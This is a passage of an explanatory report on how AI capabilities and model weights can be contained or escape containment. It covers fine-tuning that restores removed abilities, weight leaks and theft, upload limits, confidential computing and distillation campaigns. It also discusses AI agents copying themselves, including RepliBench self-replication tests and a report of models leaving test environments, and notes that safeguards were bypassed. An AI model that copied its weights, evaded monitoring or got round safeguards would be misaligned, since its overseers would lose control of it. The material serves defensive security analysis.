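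In contrast, the model had never refused the computer-attack exercises, so there was no suppressed ability to uncover. Further training improved its score on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every version scored zero unless it received hints, and so did o3, a stronger OpenAI model whose weights the company had not released. Most failures were general, such as wasting time or giving up on a promising approach.

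The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on nearly all of OpenAI's internal tests, but did about as well as o3 on a set of outside biology tests. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company released gpt-oss after its internal safety group concluded that the fine-tuned version had not reached the level OpenAI calls High. For biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

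This is a much better test for an open-weight model than counting refusals, because it measures what someone holding the weights could do after removing the refusals. But the researchers didn't try large-scale further training on the filtered documents, and they acknowledge that better tools around the model might have raised its scores. The weights also remain available while training methods improve, so the worst case may now be worse than it was in 2025.

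Part of the argument for release was that other open-weight models already did about as well in biology. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such releases could reach a dangerous level of ability even if no single model is clearly more capable than the last.

The test also produced evidence about partial filtering. OpenAI had removed some hazardous biology from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several other biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model whose data had not been reduced in this way. Half as many texts on a subject may still be more than enough for a model to learn it.

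### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI more recently tried to remove an ability from a leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data so that the release would not extend what freely available models could do. Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts, and comparing the two shows how the cuts affected results on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

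| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

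One likely reason is that exploiting a flaw depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying hard to improve. Someone who can read a large program, form a theory about how it fails and test that theory has most of the skill needed to repair the flaw or exploit it. Specialized virology is easier to separate from general skills because it depends more on facts that appear in relatively few documents.

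The timing of the removal may also matter. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the cuts could not have removed anything the base model had already learned about hacking.

By Moonshot's figures, it achieved its stated aim, since a rival open model scored higher on the same test. The UK's AI Security Institute got less reassuring results on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the institute describes Kimi as the first open-weight model at that level, although neither model completed the hardest range. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 to vetted users in June because of such abilities. About five months later, anyone could download a model that did comparably well on these tests, even though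 its developer had tried to weaken it.

Also, the 81% figure is for the model as Moonshot released it. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune it on the kind of material the company left out.

### Fine-tuning as a service

Unlike someone who holds the weights, a customer of a hosted model can fine-tune it only if the owner offers that service. Greenblatt and colleagues make the same distinction, since an ability that no reasonable prompt can bring out is useless to someone who can only write prompts but may be easy to reach for someone who can fine-tune. The right to fine-tune is therefore a separate entry in the access matrix, and the owner can grant it to some customers and not others.

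Usually the customer sends training examples, the owner runs the training, and the resulting model stays on the owner's servers. The owner can check the examples before training, test the model afterwards, and keep running its usual classifiers while the customer uses the model. If the training produced a low-rank update, the shared weights are unchanged, and the owner can withdraw the customer's version by deleting one small file.

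Checking the fine-tuning examples can miss training that restores a removed ability. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, and a screen for forbidden subjects would have let most of that text through. In the password experiments, training on examples of one ability could unlock another. To know what the training did, the owner has to test the fine-tuned model, including on subjects the customer never mentioned.

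Limiting the amount of training works only against abilities the model lacks, not those it has but suppresses. One good example may reveal a suppressed ability, so no practical limit is low enough. The small Wikipedia model, however, needed about 92 million tokens to recover biology that it had largely never learned. A customer with an allowance of 1 million tokens could send about 1% of that, and an attempt to send the rest would be easy to notice. A larger model might learn from fewer tokens, so the owner would have to measure the right limit for each model.

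## What happens to restrictions when the weights are copied

The owner of a hosted model can limit how much a customer trains it because the weights stay on the owner's servers, but that limit doesn't apply to someone with a copy of the weights. Security engineers faced the same problem with ordinary files decades ago, and their attempts to solve it show what a restriction needs to survive copying.

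### A right to read is a right to copy

Most operating systems use discretionary access control, in which a file's owner decides who may use it. A program that can read a file can usually copy its contents into a new one, and whoever creates the new file sets its permissions. Jordan (1987), in *A Guide to Understanding Discretionary Access Control in Trusted Systems*, points out that withdrawing someone's access to the original therefore doesn't affect a copy they have already made. They lose access only to later changes in the original.

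In a guide for the US National Computer Security Center, Jordan gives an example with two users. Doe has a sensitive file that only Doe can read. Drake writes a useful program and persuades Doe to run it. The program runs with Doe's rights, so it can also copy Doe's file into one that Drake can read. Drake then has the data, even though the operating system has enforced every permission correctly. Jordan concludes that discretionary control restrains only honest users. In course slides on access control, the computer scientist Sandhu lists the core drawback of discretionary control as "does not protect copies".

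Jordan also recommends that, where possible, a system should let people run a program without letting them read it. Users of a hosted model can likewise run it but cannot read its weights. Publishing the weights lets anyone read them, and therefore copy them.

### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) asks how a customer can use someone else's program without it passing the customer's data to the program's owner. A tax program has to read the taxpayer's income, so denying it access doesn't help. A leak usually leaves no sign, unlike a miscalculation, which gives the customer a wrong answer as evidence. Copying a model's weights also usually leaves no sign, since the original file is still there.

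Some of the leaks Lampson lists are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the program's owner can read. Less obvious ones include encoding information in the bill the program sends for its services, or in how heavily it loads the machine, which another program can observe. Lampson called the last kind a covert channel, meaning a path that nobody intended to carry information.

The safest rule would forbid a confined program to keep memory between runs or call any other program. Lampson considered this impractical, since a program can hardly do anything without calling the operating system. A more realistic rule requires everything a confined program calls to be either trusted or confined. The customer must also determine what goes into the bill and the covert channels, which might require the operating system to slow the program down to hide how much computing it is doing. Because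 this could be inefficient, Lampson offers a less demanding alternative: accept some leakage and limit its rate.

A rate limit protects large secrets much better than small ones. If each bill can carry 10 hidden bits, a 128-bit password would leak in 13 bills. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, contains 1.12 trillion bits, so leaking it would take 112 billion bills.

Lampson also stressed that confinement applies to a particular run of a program, not to the program itself. An operator can confine every run on its own machines, but someone who runs a copy elsewhere decides what constraints apply there.

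### Labels and originator control

Armed forces wanted restrictions that would stay with information when someone copied it. In mandatory access control, the system gives each file a label and each user a clearance, and users cannot change either at will. The Bell–LaPadula model, which dates from the same year as Lampson's note, has two main rules: a program may not read data above its own level or write to a file below it.

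In Jordan's example, the second rule stops the theft. Drake's program runs at Doe's level and can read the sensitive file, but the system blocks it from writing to Drake's file, which has a lower label.

Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, explains the reasoning. The system does not know what a program does, so it has to assume that anything the program reads may end up in anything it writes. When a program combines data, the result gets a label at least as restrictive as each source's. If one file contains salaries and another contains medical records,

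{salary} ⊕ {medical} = {salary, medical},

so only someone cleared for both may read the combination. Covert channels are outside the scope of these rules.

The rules would make a hosted model useless if they were applied strictly. The server reads secret weights to compute each answer, so every answer would be as secret as the weights and no ordinary customer could see one. The host therefore has to exempt answers. Sandhu mentions such exceptions, in which a trusted process clears information for release, and says they usually fall outside the labelling framework. For a hosted model, the exception covers everything the company sells, and it also lets people collect answers to train another model.

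Originator control is a compromise between mandatory and discretionary access control. US intelligence agencies mark some documents to show that recipients need the originator's approval to pass them on. *Originator Control in Usage Control* (Park and Sandhu, 2002) explains that the restriction also applies to copies and to new documents that include the original, as it would with mandatory labels. But the originator can choose different rules for each recipient. A recipient who owns a copy cannot relax the rules, because only the originator can do so.

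Both methods work only if every machine that handles the data enforces them. A computer that ignores labels will copy a top-secret file like any other. Park and Sandhu note that traditional originator control worked only within a closed system, where a central authority could check each request. To extend it beyond such a system, they would encrypt the document and issue licences for its use. The recipient could open the document only through tamper-resistant software or hardware that obeys the licence. They admit that it is "still not easy" to make such a component trustworthy on a hostile machine.

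### What a copy keeps

An ordinary weights file cannot make another computer enforce access restrictions. Copying the weights therefore preserves restrictions built into them, but not those enforced by the surrounding software and machines.

| Restriction | What happens to it on a copy |
|---|---|
| Limits on an agent's tools, files and network | Lost |
| Classifiers, fallback models and checks on users | Lost |
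| Logs, bans and the power to withdraw the model | Lost |
| A low privilege setting inside the computation | Lost, unless the developer deleted the unused parts |
| Trained refusals | Kept until someone trains them away |
| Absence of an ability | Kept until someone teaches the model that ability |

A copy also lacks the original operator's credentials. Someone who copied the weights behind the invoice-paying agent could not use them to pay the firm's suppliers, but could use the model's abilities with any services they can obtain themselves.

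The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the safeguards on the open-weight models it tested hardly hindered its evaluations.

The same loss of control benefits many honest users. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient data to the developer, and the developer cannot change or withdraw the model once the hospital relies on it.

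Anyone who wants to run a copy still needs suitable hardware. A 140-gigabyte model needs at least two chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and Kimi K3 needs at least 20. But people can rent chips, and the prices are not much of an obstacle. At the developers' advertised rates, AISI estimated that one long run through a simulated network attack cost $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with the closed models used for comparison. Smaller models also catch up. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Open-weight models* that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier AI within a year.

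### Open release, leaks and theft

Developers of open-weight models give up these controls deliberately. They can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but unlike Park and Sandhu's licences, it is only a legal document. To enforce it, the developer has to find whoever broke it and go to court.

Weights can also spread further than their developer intended. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted them publicly. Meta had decided who could read the file, but every approved researcher could make a copy with no restrictions. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online without the company's permission. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive, said an employee of an early customer had leaked it.

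Outsiders have also stolen weights. In October 2022, an intruder broke into the systems of NovelAI, a company that sells AI writing and image generation, and the company's image models soon circulated online. By contrast, when intruders gained unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, nobody reported a theft of the weights, and Anthropic could still cut off the intruders' access.

The public knows about the LLaMA, Mistral and NovelAI cases because somebody published the files. A government or a competitor that stole weights would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might never notice. The known cases are therefore weak evidence of how often theft happens.

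### An agent that copies itself

An AI agent might also copy the model it runs on. It would need the weights, a machine to run them on and a way to pay for the machine.

An agent built on a hosted model can normally use the model, as a customer does, but cannot access its weights. It could copy its notes and software to another computer, but the copy would still depend on the owner's servers, and the owner could disconnect it. An agent built on an open-weight model does not need to steal its weights, because it can download them from the same public site as everyone else.

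AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) tested five models on the skills they would need to copy themselves. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining resources, obtaining model weights, setting up a copy on another machine and keeping it running. A task counted as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. By this measure, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 groups when only the hardest versions of the tasks counted. The models did worst at passing identity checks and at keeping copies running reliably. AISI concluded that these models did not yet pose a credible threat of copying themselves, but that they were improving quickly.

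Allowing ten attempts makes the scores look high. If attempts are independent and a model succeeds in any one with probability *p*, its chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

The chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts reaches 50% when *p*, the chance of success on each attempt, is only 6.7%. A model would also have to complete every stage. With an even chance at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 6% of the time. But an agent that can retry without anyone noticing does get ten or more attempts.

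AISI reported in December 2025 that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%, although it still thought a real attempt would probably fail. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023.

The 2025 scores are best treated as a minimum for current models, because in April 2026 Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. The scores also measure only what a model can do when somebody asks it to, not whether it would try by itself.

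An operator's most useful response is ordinary least privilege. An agent has no reason to read the storage that holds the weights, and few agents need to rent computers. Several models left their test environments in 2026, so such limits can fail, but internet access alone is not enough to obtain a hosted model's weights.

### Limits on outgoing data

A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, or 1.12 trillion bits. Sending it over a connection of one billion bits per second takes 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes.

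| Model | File size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights, two bytes each | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 31 hours |
| The same model, half a byte each | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 8 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 3.5 hours | 14 days |

Limits on outgoing data give people time to notice and stop an unusual transfer. Someone watching has little chance of stopping a transfer that takes 19 minutes, but a good chance of stopping one that takes 31 hours. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2024) makes the case for such limits. Weights are enormous and answers are short, so a server can do its job without enough outgoing capacity to leak the weights quickly. In effect, this is Lampson's alternative of limiting a channel's capacity instead of closing it.

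Suppose a group of servers sends out a million answers a day, averaging 2 kilobytes each, for a total of 2 gigabytes. If the operator caps outgoing traffic at 2.2 gigabytes a day, an intruder who uses only the spare 0.2 gigabytes needs 700 days to copy a 140-gigabyte model. An intruder who replaces all the answers with pieces of the weights needs only 64 days, but customers would notice within minutes. The main danger is a method between these two, in which the intruder hides a little data in each answer.

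The cap on outgoing data must apply separately to each group of machines that holds a copy of the weights. A company that sends out a billion 2-kilobyte answers a day produces 2 terabytes of text, which is more than the size of Kimi K3's weights. A single cap across all its servers would have to allow that much, so a thief could in principle take all the weights in a day through one group.

The method also assumes that all data leaves through the capped connection. A cap doesn't stop an employee from carrying out a disk or an administrator from raising the limit. Engineers need a faster route for moving weights between data centres, and that route needs separate protection. A thief may also accept a slightly worse copy, in which case compressing the weights would shorten the transfer further. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit the outgoing bandwidth of the systems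 that hold its weights.

### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organization RAND, identifies 38 ways attackers might steal weights and proposes five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
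| 3 | Organized criminals and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

Many of the recommendations are familiar from least privilege. Companies should keep few copies of the weights, let few people access them and check every program that reads them. RAND's researchers thought companies could not reach the fifth level quickly and would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

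Companies have disclosed only part of how their security compares with these levels. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced security measures meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated insiders. This is close to the third level. In 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended levels from two to four for different dangerous abilities. A recommended level is a target, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company meets it, because publishing a full description of its defences would help attackers.

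In its June 2026 assessment of Mythos 5, Anthropic did not rule out that a well-resourced state could steal the weights, so it had apparently not reached the fifth level.

### Encrypted weights and hardware keys

A developer can encrypt a stored weights file so that it is useless to a thief without the key. But a chip needs the decrypted weights to run the model, and somebody might be able to copy them at that point.

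Homomorphic encryption computes directly on encrypted numbers, so a machine can run the model without decrypting the weights. Its security depends only on the mathematics being sound and the key staying secret. But calculations take at least thousands of times longer, which makes it impractical for large language models.

A faster method, called confidential computing, relies on hardware. The chip encrypts its own memory and proves to a separate key server which program it is running. The server sends the key that decrypts the weights only if it recognizes both the chip and the program. This is much like Park and Sandhu's arrangement, with the encrypted file in place of their protected document, the key server issuing the licence, and the chip as the tamper-resistant component that enforces it. Developers could place a model on customers' machines without letting the customers read the weights.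 They could also effectively withdraw the model by refusing to issue new keys.

This protection depends on the chip having no exploitable flaw, on the approved program not leaking the weights, and on the people who run the key server. Like Anderson's scheme, it also depends on physical security. In October 2025, academic researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that defeated the protections of current server chips using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the machine, so the weakness is tolerable in a guarded data centre but serious if the machine belongs to the person the developer wants to keep out.

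Keys also lack the protection that weights get from their size. A 256-bit key would fit into 26 of the ten-bit bills in the earlier example, so a limit on outgoing data hardly slows its theft. A thief who needs both the key and the encrypted file still has to move the file, but if the developer has already given it to customers, the thief needs to steal only the key. Anyone who extracts the real weights from a single chip has an ordinary file that will run on any suitable machine without a licence.

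### Fine-tuned, merged and compressed copies

People usually modify published weights by fine-tuning them, compressing them or combining them with other models. Each modification produces a new file that the original developer may not know about.

Compression usually means storing each weight with fewer bits. Rounding a weight from 0.5037 to 0.5 hardly affects the model's answers, but it changes the file. Websites often recognize a forbidden file by its hash, a short code calculated from its contents, and changing a single weight gives the file a different hash. A site that blocks the original by its hash will therefore let compressed versions through unless it also examines how they behave.

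The simplest way to merge two fine-tuned versions of the same model is to average their weights:

*W* = ½(*W*₁ + *W*₂)

Suppose a weight was 0.50 in the original model. One developer's refusal training raised it to 0.60, and someone else's fine-tuning for story-writing lowered it to 0.48. Merging the two models by averaging their weights gives 0.54, which keeps half of each change. Half of the change from refusal training may be too little for the merged model to refuse reliably, so a person merging models to get better stories could weaken the refusals without meaning to. Merging can also give a model abilities that its developer left out, if the other model has them.

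Under mandatory labels, a merged model would inherit the restrictions on both of the models it was made from, just as a file combining salaries and medical records inherits the restrictions on both. But no system tracks labels across the computers where hobbyists merge models, and the weights contain no record of where they came from.

The leaked Mistral model went through several of these steps. Mistral had made it by further training Meta's Llama 2, and the leaked version was already compressed. Hobbyists expanded it and used it in new merged models. According to Mensch, the leaked file contained a watermark, a hidden mark that shows where a copy came from. This may help a company find out who leaked a model, but it doesn't recover the copies.

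A developer could not recall copied weights even if everybody were willing to help, because it would first have to find every copy and every model fine-tuned from one, including those on machines that never connect to the internet. For the same reason, the developer cannot repair a flaw in copies that other people hold. It can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the old one can keep using it.

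### How much time withholding buys

Keeping weights secret stops being useful for containment once anyone can download a model with similar abilities. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long that takes. For each major open-weight model, Raschka compared the date its weights became public with the date a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on an index of general ability.

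| Open-weight model | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Between releases, the lag grows daily. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on the index, and Kimi scored 337. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. As Raschka notes, companies may have had private models that reached these scores earlier, so the true lag may be longer.

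Extrapolating from such figures can produce wrong forecasts. In Dborin's *Prediction*, the founder of an AI company forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026, but on that day Raschka found open models about three months behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, up from about three months in its October 2025 estimate. There is no clear sign in these numbers that the gap is about to close.

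The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private ones. One possible reason is that public questions end up in training data, which would make open models look better than they are.

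For containment, the lag in dangerous abilities matters more than the lag in general ability. On cybersecurity, AISI put open models' lag behind closed ones at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It compared the models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks, where the gap was larger. AISI says it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to improve their performance. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached a similar figure for Epoch AI in October.

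A model can be closer to the frontier overall than in a particular field. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's index, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse than the newest closed models at cyber tasks. After testing its successor, AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held, while models that anyone could download had continued to become more capable.

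The time that withholding buys is therefore roughly

the shorter of (time until the weights leak, time until a comparable open model appears).

Suppose an open model with the withheld ability appears after six months. Someone who steals the weights after one month gets the ability five months before people who wait for the open model. Even if nobody steals the weights, withholding the ability delays access by only six months. Stronger security cannot extend that period, although it keeps the developer's best model out of reach at any given time. Theft is therefore most damaging when a model is new and far ahead of all others.

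Claude Mythos Preview is the best example of how developers and defenders can use the time before an open-weight model has similar abilities. Anthropic restricted the model in April 2026, and its partners used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that an open-weight model from Z.ai had similarly strong abilities to build complete attacks. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but AISI similarly found that safeguards barely hindered its own tests of earlier open-weight models.

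Five months was long enough to find many flaws, but users are protected only once they install the repairs. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks after the fixes were public but before users had received them. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender who uses a head start to publish repairs may therefore also help attackers who have an open-weight model, unless the repairs reach users quickly.

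## Copying an ability through a model's answers

Anyone who collects enough answers from a hosted model can train another model to do much of what the hosted model does, even if the owner keeps the weights secure. In this process, called distillation, the model that supplies the answers is the teacher and the model trained on them is the student. Anyone with permission to use a model can therefore partly copy it, much as a program with permission to read a file can write its contents elsewhere. The copy is partial because the student can learn only from what the answers show.

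### What the student learns from an answer

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one. In 2015, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described a method in which the student learns to match all of these probabilities. If *T*(*v*) is the teacher's probability for token *v* and *S*(*v*) is the student's, the loss at one step is

−Σ *T*(*v*) log₂ *S*(*v*),

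summed over the whole vocabulary. It is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Customers of a hosted model don't normally see all the probabilities. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helps to build open models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation today usually means training on the text alone. If the teacher picked token *y*, the loss is then

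−log₂ *S*(*y*).

As an invented example, suppose both models complete the sentence "The patient probably has" and consider only three words.

| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | −log₂ *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| flu | 50% | 25% | 2 |
| tonsillitis | 25% | 25% | 2 |
| measles | 25% | 50% | 1 |

With the full probabilities, the loss is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75 bits, and it would fall to 1.5 if the student matched the teacher. The student can learn from a single example that flu is twice as likely as either alternative.

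With text alone, the student might see only the word "flu". Its loss on that word is 2 bits, and training raises the probability it gives to flu, but a single answer doesn't show how high that probability should be. The student needs many answers to learn the proportions. Even in 100 answers, the share that mention flu will typically differ from the teacher's probability by about 5 percentage points. Averaged over many answers, the text loss is also 1.75 bits, so the student learns the same proportions from text, but more slowly.

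It also matters whether the text includes the working behind an answer. For 17 × 23, the answer "391" teaches one product, while the working (17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 3 = 51, and 340 + 51 = 391) teaches a method that also works for other numbers. Many current models write out long working, known as a reasoning trace, before they answer. Distillers particularly want these traces. According to Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, answers without them would be very hard to train on.

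### Copying behaviour and extracting weights

Distillation transfers behaviour from a teacher model to a student model. The student has its own weights, often a different number of them, and they need not resemble the teacher's. Parameter extraction instead means trying to work out the teacher's weights by sending it requests.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, in a mathematically equivalent form, for less than $20. For the smaller one, that layer is a table of about 50 million numbers. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much more widely used model, would cost under $2,000. The attack didn't recover the earlier layers, where most of the weights are, and it relied on information about token probabilities that a host can withhold. OpenAI and Google changed their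 services in response.

Distillation has achieved far more. AI companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. A student model can also overtake its teacher. Lambert thinks distillation explains much of why Claude Sonnet was once ahead of Claude Opus, the larger model that had helped to train it.

### The allegations of 2026

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that the Chinese company DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models and had found new ways to disguise it (Taipei Times, 2026). On February 23, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

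In June, Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers about Alibaba. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), and most of the figures were much larger.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
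|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no figure |
| SenseTime | – | no figure |

Anthropic also says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers Claude's answers, and kept some of the exchanges for training. Moonshot allegedly used 5,380 accounts for this.

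The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made no statement by the day after the February accusation, according to *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (Free Press Journal, 2026). Alibaba did not respond to a Chinese state newspaper in June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, who called the claims an attempt to hold China back. Tian had headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

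In July, Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, came close to the best American models. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's corporate business, denied that K3 copied existing models and credited its performance to original changes in its architecture (李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). The next day, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling US models, and officials named Claude Fable 5 among them. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

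Fable had also been available for three days in June, so the interval was actually about five weeks. That is still very little time to train a model of K3's size, although Moonshot could have added Fable's answers late in training. Lambert thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3. But the joke isn't evidence against the accusation about older models. Five months before K3 appeared, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, and it says that most of the customer requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus.

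China's government called the accusations baseless, and its Ministry of Commerce added in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that many US companies distil Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reports that one US company, Thinking Machines, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, so Thinking Machines did not need fraudulent accounts.

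### How much distillation explains

The NSA, CISA and FBI make the strongest claim in a joint advisory (2026), where they call distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Some of the supporting detail is hard to believe. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025.

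Lambert considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February accusation negligible. He estimated 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That could noticeably improve the later stages of training, for which his team's Olmo 3 model used a comparable dataset of 20 billion tokens. It would also be cheap, costing about $4 million to $10 million at $25 per million tokens, half of Fable's output price.

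The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total. Not all of them became training examples. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help with its research.

The volume of copied answers matters less if most of a model's skill comes from another stage of training. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) argues that distilled text mainly provides a starting point. The larger gains come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks that software can check and learns from its successes. Another model's answers are a poor substitute at this stage because the model has to learn from its own attempts. DeepSeek had already trained one reasoning model this way without distilled examples, although less efficiently.

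Beren is not neutral, because his company, Zyphra, distils other models. But Lambert also thinks distillation's share of the final result is shrinking, and notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. 李 reports that even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticized K3's release, accepted that distillation could not account for the model's performance.

Anthropic replies that in its own experiments, distillation produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, though it gives no figures. This is compatible with Beren's argument, since a good starting point can save a lot of work. Distillation therefore seems to be a valuable shortcut for companies that could make much of the same progress without it. According to the blog Interconnected, blocking distillation would set some Chinese developers back only temporarily, and would hurt small independent ones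 most.

### Defences and their costs

Limiting outgoing data can slow the theft of weights, but it does little against distillation because the distiller wants the model's answers rather than its weights.

Limits on each account don't help much either. The 28.8 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba were spread over 25,000 accounts and 45 days, which is about 26 per account per day. Many programmers send more than that, so a cap low enough to stop the campaign would have stopped them too. Alibaba allegedly peaked later at nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 each. A cap could have prevented that, but Alibaba could have used more accounts.

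Identity checks are supposed to make extra accounts hard to get. Uren describes a grey market that sells Chinese users access to American models at 70% to 90% below the official price. Its suppliers get around regional blocks and identity checks, sometimes by recruiting real people to pass the checks. Most customers want only to use the models, but the resellers keep customers' conversations and sell them to AI developers as a sideline. Anthropic says SenseTime bought such transcripts, which would let it train on Claude's answers without opening an account. The requests come from people doing ordinary work, so an enforcement point that examines each one detects nothing unusual.

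Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts. In one kind of prompt it has seen, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. This request is harmless by itself but suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A company that uses one standard prompt to process its customers' records also produces repetitive traffic. To tell the two apart, the host has to work out who controls the accounts, and it can require users it suspects to prove their identity.

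Another defence is to hide the model's reasoning. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning trace instead of the full text. Anthropic reports that several developers still found ways to recover some of the hidden traces, and it has since added further protections. Hiding the traces also makes it harder for ordinary users to check how the model reached an answer. Interconnects notes that researchers, too, had used the traces of Google's Gemini for prominent early work before Google hid them.

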